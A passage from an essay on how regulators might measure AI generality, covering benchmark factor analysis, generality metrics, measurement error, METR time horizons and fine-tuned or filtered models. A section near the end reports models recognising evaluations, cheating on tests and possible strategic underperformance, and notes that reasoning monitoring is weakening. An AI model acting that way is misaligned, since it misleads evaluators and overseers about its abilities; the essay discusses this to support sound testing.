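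G = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₖvₖ

Here z₁ to zₖ are the model's standardised scores on k tests, and v₁ to vₖ are the weights. In the invented table, the weights are 0.60, 0.57 and 0.56. Chatbot E is 1.41, 1.50 and 1.58 standard deviations above average on the three tests, so its factor score is 2.6. The five factor scores have a variance of 2.70 and the three tests have a total variance of 3, so this first component accounts for 90% of it.

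Factor analysis, which is closely related to principal component analysis, splits each test score into a part shared by several tests and a part specific to one test, including luck. Principal component analysis doesn't make this split, so percentages from the two methods aren't strictly comparable. With either method, analysts often repeat the calculation on random data and keep only the dimensions larger than chance would produce. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies factor analysis with models in place of people, and describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive.

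### Results for language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). One version of OpenAI's InstructGPT had by far the best reasoning score, 3.58, but scored only 0.47 for language modelling. BLOOM, an open model, scored 1.06 for language modelling and about zero for reasoning. The sample was too small for a good statistical fit, although a second method better suited to small samples produced nearly the same three groups.

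Studies with more models have mostly found one large factor. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They expected four abilities beneath a general factor, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, but that structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. A general factor plus one smaller factor for reading and knowledge fitted acceptably. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor across ten standard benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports one factor that explains almost 70% of the variance in another dataset, though two smaller factors were also larger than expected by chance.

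| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor: 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor: 75% |
| Krakauer, all periods together | 19 | 5 | First component: 90% |

The number of factors depends partly on which tests a study includes. Four of the 27 tasks in the 2023 study measured how well models handle raw language, mostly by predicting the next word, and those four make up most of the language-modelling factor. The two larger studies had no tests of that kind, so they couldn't have found that factor. Ilić and Gignac's tests were all text, and their three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with one another. Ilić and Gignac accept that this narrow selection may have inflated the 66%.

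Haznitrama and colleagues read their 75% as a sign that the ten benchmarks largely measure the same thing. They also adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on patients. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes already known to be empty. Several models scored close to zero on a hard version with pictures, even though they had a record of every earlier move. People averaged 0.88 out of 1 without any record. On a set of picture puzzles, models' scores correlated at only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. At most ten models took these tests, so the correlation is rough, but it suggests that a strong factor in one set of tests may predict little about performance on tests outside it.

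### A falling share based on very few models

Krakauer tracked the first component over time, using four tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

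According to Krakauer, the share peaked while every laboratory followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, which improved all abilities together, and fell as laboratories specialised. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 did especially well on hard mathematics and science.

The 64% comes from only four models, which is far too few. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the tests had nothing in common. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models in the previous period, the first component reached 64% about one time in 20, and with four models this would happen by chance more often. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period allows no statistical test and calls the result descriptive.

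The earlier decline has better support. With a fifth test added, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods. Each period has seven models, and both figures are well above chance. But Krakauer doesn't directly test whether the gap between two such small groups could be due to chance.

Krakauer also subtracts the first component from the scores and finds that the leftover scores have an average correlation of −0.24 between tests. He takes this as evidence of hidden specialisation, with models gaining one skill at the expense of another. Most of the negative correlation probably comes from the subtraction itself. When five tests have nearly equal weights, each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is high on one test has to be low on others. The average correlation will then be around −0.25 whatever the models are like.

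### Why the scores rise together

The correlations may come from a general ability inside the models, but there are other possible reasons. The simplest is progress, since newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each of five tests. Removing that trend lowers the first component's share from 90% to 77%, so progress explains some of the factor but not most of it.

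Model size has a similar effect. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its general factor score. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. The average correlation between scores on 19 tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters. Since 0.48 is still substantial, this supports the weaker claim that size explains part of the correlation.

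Kearns' other evidence is less convincing. An ordinary factor analysis gave one factor that explained 72% of the variance the tasks share. Kearns' preferred model, which accounts for size, gave two factors instead, at 41% and 36%. But that model also rescales the scores, stretching differences near 0% and 100%. Rescaling them without accounting for size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor. This is also a problem for a regulator, because a company could change the number of factors by arguing for a different scale.

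Shared training data may also produce the correlations. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers aim for high scores on the same popular benchmarks. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised a similar objection to Spearman in 1916, arguing that tests will correlate if they draw on overlapping sets of small abilities, even without a general ability. Suppose two tests each require 100 facts, 60 of which are the same, and each model knows a random selection of facts. The two scores will have a correlation of 0.6. None of these studies separates this effect from a general ability.

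A regulator who only wants to predict a model's scores on tests that haven't been run may not care which explanation is right, as long as new models resemble old ones. The explanation matters more if a company can build a model whose scores don't follow the usual pattern.

### Adding two single-skill systems

Suppose the analyst adds two more systems to the invented table, a theorem prover that can only do mathematics and a program that can only write, and recalculates the first component for all seven.

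| System | Writing | Mathematics | Programming | New factor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 30 | −0.2 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 30 | 0.2 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 60 | −0.2 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 50 | 0.0 |
| E | 70 | 80 | 80 | 0.2 |
| Theorem prover | 0 | 100 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Writing program | 100 | 0 | 0 | −2.4 |

The correlation between writing and mathematics drops from 0.92 to −0.57, and the first component's share drops from 90% to 52%, even though the five chatbots' abilities haven't changed. The component now contrasts mathematics with writing and gives almost no weight to programming. As a result, the theorem prover gets the highest score, and chatbot E, the best of the five chatbots at everything, ties with B. The direction of a component is arbitrary, so the software could just as well have given the writing program the highest score.

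The published studies don't run into this problem because they include only language models. A chess engine or a weather model can't take the tests. The factors found in these studies therefore describe differences among systems that are already fairly broad, and a regulator can't use them to decide which systems belong in that group.

Even among chatbots, a first component that explains a large share of the variance doesn't mean the models are general. If every score in the original table were half as high, the correlations would be the same and the first component would still explain 90% of the variance, but no chatbot would reach 50 on any test. If all five scored 95 on everything, there would be no variance and therefore no general factor, although all five would be competent in every domain tested.

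An individual factor score doesn't measure breadth either because, like an arithmetic mean, it lets a high score on one test offset low scores on others. With the original weights, a chatbot that scored 50 on all three tests would have a factor score of zero, and so would one that scored 100 in writing and about 13 in each of the others. With a competence bar of 50, the first passes all three tests and the second passes only writing.

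Factor analysis is more useful for choosing the tests because it can help a regulator avoid counting one ability as ten domains. As Kearns explains, mathematics tests should correlate more closely with one another than with history tests.

### Measuring generality in a single system

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, make the same complaint about g, calling it "a feature of the population sample". They propose a measure that can be calculated from one system's results alone and that separates the system's generality from its capability.

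The evaluator plots the system's success rate against the difficulty of the tasks. Capability, Ψ, is the area under that curve, which is also how Burden and colleagues' EU test calculates ability scores. Generality depends on how closely the curve resembles a single step. A fully general system solves every task up to some level of difficulty, whatever kind of task it is, and none beyond it. The formulas are:

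spread = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality = 1 / spread

To find M, the evaluator multiplies the success rate at each difficulty by that difficulty and calculates the area under the resulting curve. M is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale generality to run from −1 to +1. The table applies the formulas to four invented systems on a test with difficulties from 0 to 10.

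| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | Infinite | +1 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |
| 90% of the tasks at every difficulty | 9 | 3 | 0.33 | 0 |

The main advantage is that nobody has to divide the tasks into domains first. In the paper's example, two agents both average 0.625 on six tasks. One has fairly even scores but fails every problem of a particular type, however easy. The other solves nearly all the easy problems and few of the hard ones. Comparing the six scores would make the first agent look more general, but the new measure rates the second as more general, because an agent that fails a whole type of problem also fails the easy problems of that type.

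The measure can also identify general individuals where there is no general factor. When 496 people tried 23 mazes, no factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, yet some participants were very general. In a test of completing letter sequences, two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people tested. The programs solved some hard sequences with arithmetic patterns but failed easy ones of other kinds.

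The measure would need several additions to work as a legal test. A system that solves all of the easiest tasks and nothing else has infinite generality, so the law would have to set a minimum capability. The rescaled version gives zero both to a model that solves 90% of tasks and to one that solves 10%, if the rate is the same at every difficulty. A chess engine could look perfectly general on a test of only chess problems, so the regulator would have to choose a broad set of tasks.

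The result also depends on how the evaluator defines difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers by species. The most general was a kind of decision tree under one definition of difficulty and a support vector machine under another. For AI models, a difficulty level would have to mean the same thing in law as in mathematics, and Romero and colleagues' estimates suggest that the existing ADeLe levels don't.

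### A principal component for the EU's stricter tier

Hobbhahn and colleagues use a principal component to set the weights in their proposed test for high-impact capabilities under the EU AI Act. Their example uses 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a broad exam; GPQA-diamond, a set of very hard science questions; the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems; and HumanEval, a programming test. The first component explains 69% of the variance, and the next two explain 18% and 6%. With benchmark results written as fractions, a model's score is:

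2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPT-4o, their illustrative threshold, scores 0.99, and nine of the 33 models reach it. A component is easier to defend here than in a test of generality because this tier concerns how capable a model is. But a model can still pass without breadth. One with 77% on each of the first three benchmarks and zero in programming would score 1.04, above the threshold. It would also clear the minimum scores that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest for screening out weak models early.

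The data have obvious errors, and Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the exercise as a proof of concept with many known failures. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. The 73.3% listed for Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on the hardest MATH problems must be wrong, because it is slightly higher than the score for OpenAI's o1-preview.

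Because the weights all come from the same table, an error like this in testing one company's model slightly changes the formula for everyone else's. The effect is probably small, since the ranking barely moved when Hobbhahn and colleagues removed 20 of the models at random. They also suggest using a plain average instead, since the four weights are almost equal. A regulator should probably prefer the average, because a company can check it without any statistics and the weights stay the same when another model joins the table.

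## Choosing a cutoff and checking that it is stable

A plain average still needs a cutoff. Companies will want to know whether their models would fall on the same side of it if somebody else ran the test, or if the regulator ran it again next year. A regulator can check much of this before writing the cutoff into law.

### Looking for a natural gap

The easiest cutoff to defend would be in a wide gap between scores, with narrow systems well below it and general ones well above. To look for such a gap, the regulator sorts the scores and subtracts each one from the next. The 15 averages that Burden and colleagues published run from 0.57 to 5.33, and these are the four widest gaps.

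| Model below the gap | Model above the gap | Width | Models above |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-mini (4.44) | OpenAI o1 (5.33) | 0.89 | 1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters (2.85) | Llama-3.2-90B (3.63) | 0.78 | 8 |
| Davinci-002 (0.90) | Llama-3.2-1B (1.61) | 0.71 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (1.61) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (2.30) | 0.69 | 12 |

None of them is convincing. If the 13 scores between the lowest and highest were scattered at random, the widest gap would average 1.1 and would be at least 0.89 about three-quarters of the time.

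The second gap exists mainly because of which model sizes were tested, although a cutoff of 3.25 would divide the models almost in half and none of them would be close to it. Llama-3.2 scores 2.63 with 11 billion parameters and 3.63 with 90 billion. Scores in these families rise fairly steadily with size, so a version with 30 billion would probably score about 3.1, inside the gap.

The larger problem is that the sample contains only language models. Sorting them can separate strong models from weak ones, but it can't show where to draw the line between narrow and general systems.

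A better sample would include systems that almost everyone considers narrow, such as a speech transcriber and a chess engine, alongside the chatbots. It would also need many doubtful cases, such as adapted protein models and transcribers that also translate, because leaving them out would create an artificial gap between narrow and general systems. Giving every system a text exam would also create an artificial gap, because the chess engine can't read the questions and would score zero.

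The sample should also be much larger. With 100 systems scattered at random, the widest gap would average only 5% of the range, compared with 23% for 15 systems, so a real break would be easier to recognise. Even a real break might disappear, since a legal cutoff gives developers a reason to build models that score just below it.

### How often measurement error changes the verdict

A model whose true average is 3.90, the same as GPT-4o's published figure, could score above a cutoff of 4.0 through measurement error alone. Burden and colleagues give no margin of error for their averages, but this example assumes a standard error of 0.1, meaning that a test result typically misses the true value by about that much. The cutoff is then one standard error above the true average, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, the model will score above 4.0 and wrongly count as general 16% of the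 time.

Averaging several independent tests divides the standard error by the square root of the number of tests, so averaging four tests halves it to 0.05.

The regulator can also create a grey zone around the cutoff and withhold a verdict on any model that scores inside it. The table shows what happens to the model at 3.90 if the zone extends two standard errors on either side of 4.0.

| Tests averaged | Wrong verdict without a grey zone | Grey zone | Wrong verdict with a grey zone | No verdict |
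|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3.80 to 4.20 | 0.1% | 84% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 3.90 to 4.10 | 0.003% | 50% |
| 16 | 0.003% | 3.95 to 4.05 | Almost zero | 2.3% |

After one test, the grey zone prevents nearly all wrong verdicts, but mostly because models in the zone get no verdict. The sensible procedure is to test every model once and retest only those in the zone. In Burden and colleagues' sample, only GPT-4o and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen would need retesting.

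The company must not be allowed to choose which result counts. A model with a true score of 4.1 should count as general, but a single test would wrongly exempt it 16% of the time. If the company could run four tests and submit the lowest score, the chance of a wrongful exemption would rise to 50%.

Repetition also helps less than the table suggests if every test uses the same questions. Repeating the same questions averages out random variation in the model's answers but not in the choice of questions. If these two sources contribute equally to the variance, the chance of a wrong verdict for the model at 3.90 never falls below 8%, however many times the regulator repeats the test.

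METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has this problem with its "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. The tasks mostly involve software, so this isn't a breadth score, but it is a useful case for a regulator to study because METR publishes margins of error and has changed its tests more than once.

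METR runs each task six times, but the results are still imprecise because there are only about 230 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that, for this reason alone, the true time horizon could often be anywhere from half to double the published one. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, as Burden and colleagues do, but other reasonable curves give different time horizons for recent models, which adds to the uncertainty.

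In January 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. A legal cutoff of four or eight hours would fall inside that interval, so the test couldn't establish whether the model was above or below it. One of the time horizon's main designers, writing for METR (2026), warns against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, but adds that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. That is an argument for setting the cutoff at a reference model's score and testing the reference model and the model being assessed on the same questions.

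### Scores that go out of date

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, time horizons would grow tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two years, the period for which Burden and colleagues wanted their procedure to remain useful.

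In May METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Long tasks are expensive to calibrate because it means paying someone to spend days on each one. The January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take.

Open-ended work is harder still, because a program can't mark it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could therefore get a much better result from a regulator who tested only work that a program can mark than from a regulator who included these tasks.

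A test is saturated when models score close to the maximum on it. Krakauer measures a benchmark's power to separate models by the standard deviation of scores among models from about the same time, which shrinks towards zero as scores approach the maximum. If two models score 60% and 70% on a test of 500 questions, the gap is more than three times its standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance. A few years later, two models that differ by the same amount on a logistic scale of ability, like the one Ho and colleagues use, might score 97% and 98%. That gap is about the size of its standard error, and a few questions with wrong answer keys could hide it.

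Saturation is a problem for a law when the cutoff is near the top of the scale or moves with the best models. If the cutoff is fixed at 60%, the regulator doesn't need to distinguish a model that scores 98% from one that scores 97%. Benchmark makers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might in a year or two. A regulator with a fixed cutoff should instead spend its money on questions that help separate models just above the cutoff from those just below it.

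### Whether a revised test keeps the same order

When a regulator replaces a test, an unchanged model can end up with a different status. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, moved to new testing software and measured some older models again. These seven models have scores from both versions.

| Model | Old time horizon (minutes) | New time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
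| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 |
| OpenAI o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

Two of the seven exceed a cutoff of 100 minutes on the old version, and four exceed it on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

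No single percentage correction would fix this, because the GPT-4 scores fell while the others rose. But the order of the seven models didn't change. A regulator that raised the cutoff from 100 to 150 minutes when it adopted the new tasks would have reached the same verdict on every model.

That remedy fails if the order of the models changes. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4 of its Intelligence Index with version 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from fourth place to ninth within about a week of its debut (Pearl, 2026, *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*). If a law had covered the top four models on version 4, any cutoff on version 5 low enough to include Kimi would also have covered several models that the old cutoff left out.

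The fall might be a correction, because about 60% of the new index relies on private questions or answers, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test. Pearl also quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who thinks Chinese laboratories haven't given priority to mathematics and science. If the first explanation is right, the old result was wrong, but if Hsu is right, the new index only weights subjects differently. A regulator should find out which is true before reclassifying any model.

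### Test conditions and ordinary use

Prompts, tools, time limits and reasoning effort all affect scores, sometimes enormously, as the two ARC-AGI-3 setups showed. Smaller changes can matter too. When METR moved to the new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old software and the new. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, and both models' drops in score were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, but that could have been chance.

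The corresponding check is to run models near the cutoff under every setup that the law permits. If a model is above the cutoff under one setup and below it under another, the law has to specify which setup to use. The law also has to allow for mistakes in the analysis. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its published measurements. A company that had already paid for compliance because of such a mistake would want compensation.

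A well-run test can still be a poor guide to everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. I treat the exact ratios with caution because the benchmark figures are extrapolations rather than direct measurements by METR, and the companies may define a task differently.

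The direction is plausible, though, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and real jobs often don't. This may not matter much for the EU definition, which covers models "capable of" competent performance, because a test under good conditions is evidence of that capability.

Test results are a weaker guide to how a model will behave in use if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. There is a precedent in Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software cut emissions only under laboratory conditions. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A regulator therefore can't assume that a model will treat a test like an ordinary request. The result doesn't show that models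 hide their abilities in exams, because alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Evaluators can look for deliberate underperformance in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes such a review of GPT-5, which concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically but found many cases of cheating. Cheating raises a score and underperformance lowers it, so a regulator has to check for both. Reviewing the reasoning works only while it reflects what the model is doing, and AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A regulator could also hide test questions among ordinary user requests and compare the scores. A difference of 0.05 wouldn't matter for a model at 3.0, but it could decide whether one at 3.98 meets the cutoff.

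### Legal devices for an unstable score

If the score still varies after the regulator has run these checks, the law can allow for that in several ways. All of them make it harder for a company to know how the rules apply to it.

Scheduled recalibration keeps the test useful as models improve. Burden and colleagues recommend it, and suggest that policymakers publish the cutoff and the reasons for it. But a company may start training a model under one cutoff and release it under another. The regulator could announce changes a year ahead and let models already on sale keep their status, but then two nearly identical models could face different rules because one came out a month later. A regulator that is only replacing questions that are no longer useful should convert the old cutoff, as in the METR example, and keep the standard unchanged.

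Bands replace one large step in duties with two smaller ones. For example, a model below 3.8 might have no duties, one between 3.8 and 4.2 might have to register and take another test each year, and one above 4.2 might face the full rules. A wrong verdict then has smaller consequences, but there are two lines to dispute, and companies in the middle band may stay there for years without a settled status. Bands suit paperwork duties like the EU's. They make little sense for a crime, because a developer has either committed it or not. A ban with a 20-year prison sentence, like the one in the US bill, should apply only to systems well above the line.

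The law can also set different cutoffs for entering and leaving the category. Suppose a model has a true score of exactly 4.0 with a standard error of 0.1, and is tested twice a year for five years. With a single cutoff at 4.0, the model's status changes at about half the tests. If a model enters the category at 4.2 and leaves it only below 3.8, the chance of a change is 2.3% at any one test, or about 21% over all ten. The drawback is that a model that once scored 4.25 stays regulated at 4.0, while a new competitor that also scores 4.0 is exempt. Developers would also have a reason to present an updated model as a new one, so that the higher cutoff applies.

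Under a rebuttable presumption, the score determines a model's legal status unless somebody proves otherwise. The EU already uses presumptions based on training compute. They settle ordinary cases quickly, but a disputed model's status remains uncertain until the dispute ends, and a large company can afford a longer dispute than a small one.

The burden of proof can matter as much as the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 4.0, the standard error is 0.1 and the law requires 95% confidence. If the company must prove that its model is below the cutoff, the model has to score under about 3.84. If the regulator must prove that the model is above the cutoff, it has to score over about 4.16. In Burden and colleagues' sample, five models, including GPT-4o, would count as general under the first rule, and three would under the second.

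## Classifying fine-tuned, distilled and filtered models

A company will have the most trouble proving that its model falls below a cutoff if it sells a specialised product built on a general model. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) points out that the best models at mathematics and coding also contain knowledge of Roman history and home cooking, and that developers who want a model for one domain usually fine-tune a general one. Inherited breadth is the range of abilities that such a product keeps from the general model.

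### Why a fine-tuned model stays broad

Suppose a company fine-tunes a foundation model to draft hospital discharge letters. It starts with a copy of the model's parameters, so at first the new model can do everything the original can. The training program then goes through thousands of real letters, measures the model's error in predicting each next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error.

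Fine-tuning on the letters doesn't target the model's other abilities. The letters contain no French, so the training process doesn't measure whether a change damages the model's French. French gets worse only as a side effect, when the program changes parameters that French also depends on. This damage is usually limited because fine-tuning is much shorter than the original training. Many developers also use low-rank adaptation, a method that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

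Writing the letters also requires general abilities. The model needs grammar, some knowledge of drugs and a little reasoning to write that a patient with kidney disease should stop taking a painkiller. Training on letters therefore tends to preserve the abilities that most other writing tasks depend on.

Fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it. A model fine-tuned on many discharge letters might answer a tax question in the form of a discharge letter and fail a breadth test. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can restore hidden ones. An evaluator should therefore give a fine-tuned model clear instructions and a few examples before concluding that it is narrow.

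### Five routes to a narrow product

Fine-tuning is one of five common ways to make a specialised product, and they leave very different amounts of breadth behind.

| Route | Breadth that usually remains | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch on narrow data | Little beyond what the data contain | Breadth test, plus a check of the training data |
| Fine-tune a general model | Most of it | The same breadth test before and after |
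| Distil a general model into a smaller one | Anything from very little to most of it | Breadth test of the smaller model |
| Remove material from the training data, or abilities from the trained model | Often nearly everything outside the removed subject | Breadth test, plus a check that the removed ability stays away |
| Restrict only the deployed product | All of it, inside the model | Separate tests of the product and the model |

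**Training from scratch** is the cleanest route, but it may not always work. Michaud and colleagues showed this with an artificial task in which small neural networks had to determine whether particular digits in a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd or even number of 1s. Four simple problems each used four digits, and a compound problem used all 16. Of 40 networks trained on the compound problem alone, none had learned it after two billion examples. When the training data also included the four simple problems, 27 of 40 networks learned the compound problem, typically within 200 million examples.

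This is probably because a network can solve the four simple problems first and then combine the answers, which is far easier than handling 16 digits at once. Networks with only one hidden layer, which have less room for a two-stage calculation, succeeded 19 times out of 40 and learned much more slowly.

If medicine resembles the compound problem, a developer who trained only on discharge letters might never get a good product and would need to train more broadly to make one. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Nobody knows how many useful jobs resemble the compound problem.

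**Distillation.** A distilled model's breadth depends on what it could already do and what the larger model's outputs cover. The distilled Qwen models that did well on Burden and colleagues' test were already general models when DeepSeek trained them on R1's wide-ranging answers. A model trained from scratch only on radiology reports should acquire much less of the larger model's breadth. O'Brien and colleagues cite a proof of concept by Lee and colleagues in which distillation on filtered data kept an unwanted ability out of the new model fairly durably, but the models had at most 500 million parameters.

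Michaud and colleagues compared distillation with pruning, which deletes parts of a trained network and then retrains what is left. To make small models that predict Python code, they pruned Llama-3.2-1B, distilled Llama-3.1-8B into new networks and trained other networks from scratch. For a given size and accuracy, pruning needed much less data, partly because the pruned models benefited from Llama's original training, while the others started untrained. A company that already has a general model would have the same advantage, so the cheapest way to make a narrow product may well be to start with a general model.

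Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned models only on Python, so the comparison provides little evidence of how narrow those models were. A regulator would also need results from testing the pruned models on a broad range of tasks.

### Why it is hard to cut one skill out

Pruning a model to make it narrow is harder when its skills share neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of the digit problems, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first family. Even after they had deleted as many as they could without permanently losing the first family, brief retraining could often recover part of the second. The overlap between the two varied a lot across networks.

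They had more success with 10,000 steps of extra training that kept rewarding success on the first family of problems while pushing all the connections towards zero. After that, they couldn't recover the network's skill on the second family at any level of pruning. So it is possible to remove a skill thoroughly, at least in a tiny network with two cleanly separated families.

Language models seem harder to prune down to a single skill. When Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama and then retrained it for a while, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. Their method, which they acknowledge was simple, evidently didn't find a separate group of Python neurons, though a more sophisticated one might.

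It is still an open question whether a general model is a large collection of separate skills or gets its generality from one underlying algorithm. If it is a collection, a developer should be able to copy a few of the skills into a small specialised model. If it relies on one algorithm, a specialised model that performs as well on its own task may have to contain that algorithm, and much of the breadth would come with it.

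### Removing a subject from the training data

A developer can also keep a subject out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology relevant to biological weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on filtered versions. The strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A weaker version used a second program to keep harmless documents in the final stage, which cut the share deleted there from 9.36% to 4.96%. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

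O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that didn't show the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

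O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did no worse on tests of common sense and reading, or on the 53 subjects outside biology and medical genetics in MMLU, a broad exam. This is good news for safety, but it means that filtering out a subject doesn't make a model narrow, because the filtered model would still pass in nearly all the domains where the unfiltered one passes.

More filtering probably wouldn't help much. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the method works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data. They contrast this with filtering out toxic text, which has worked less well in other studies. Models learn reading comprehension and everyday reasoning from almost every document, so a developer could remove these abilities only by discarding most of the data, which amounts to training from scratch on narrow data.

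Removed abilities sometimes return. A few hundred steps of further training have undone most earlier attempts to suppress knowledge in finished models, and even training for an unrelated purpose weakened one of the methods that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Their filtered models held up much better, resisting up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training meant to restore the knowledge. But these models could still use the missing facts when the prompt included them. A regulator who gives credit for removing an ability should therefore check that it does not return after a fixed amount of further training, and test the model with any search tools its users will have.

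These were small, text-only models without chat training, so the results may not carry over fully to frontier models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a much larger filtered model, and the filtering had a much smaller effect. Before releasing it in October 2026, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, because anyone would be able to download and modify the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, an unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

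The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that so much of the model's hacking ability survived because it came from broad training on code, which included some security material. Moonshot hadn't set out to teach hacking. It removed the security material from two later stages of training but kept the general coding tasks, which presumably kept producing the kind of transferable gains that the UK bill's clause covers.

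The two cases differ in ways that probably matter. O'Brien and colleagues removed facts from the start of training. Moonshot tried to remove a skill closely related to one it wanted to keep, and it started from K3, which could already hack a little. Removal is likely to work best when the unwanted ability depends on information that appears in few places.

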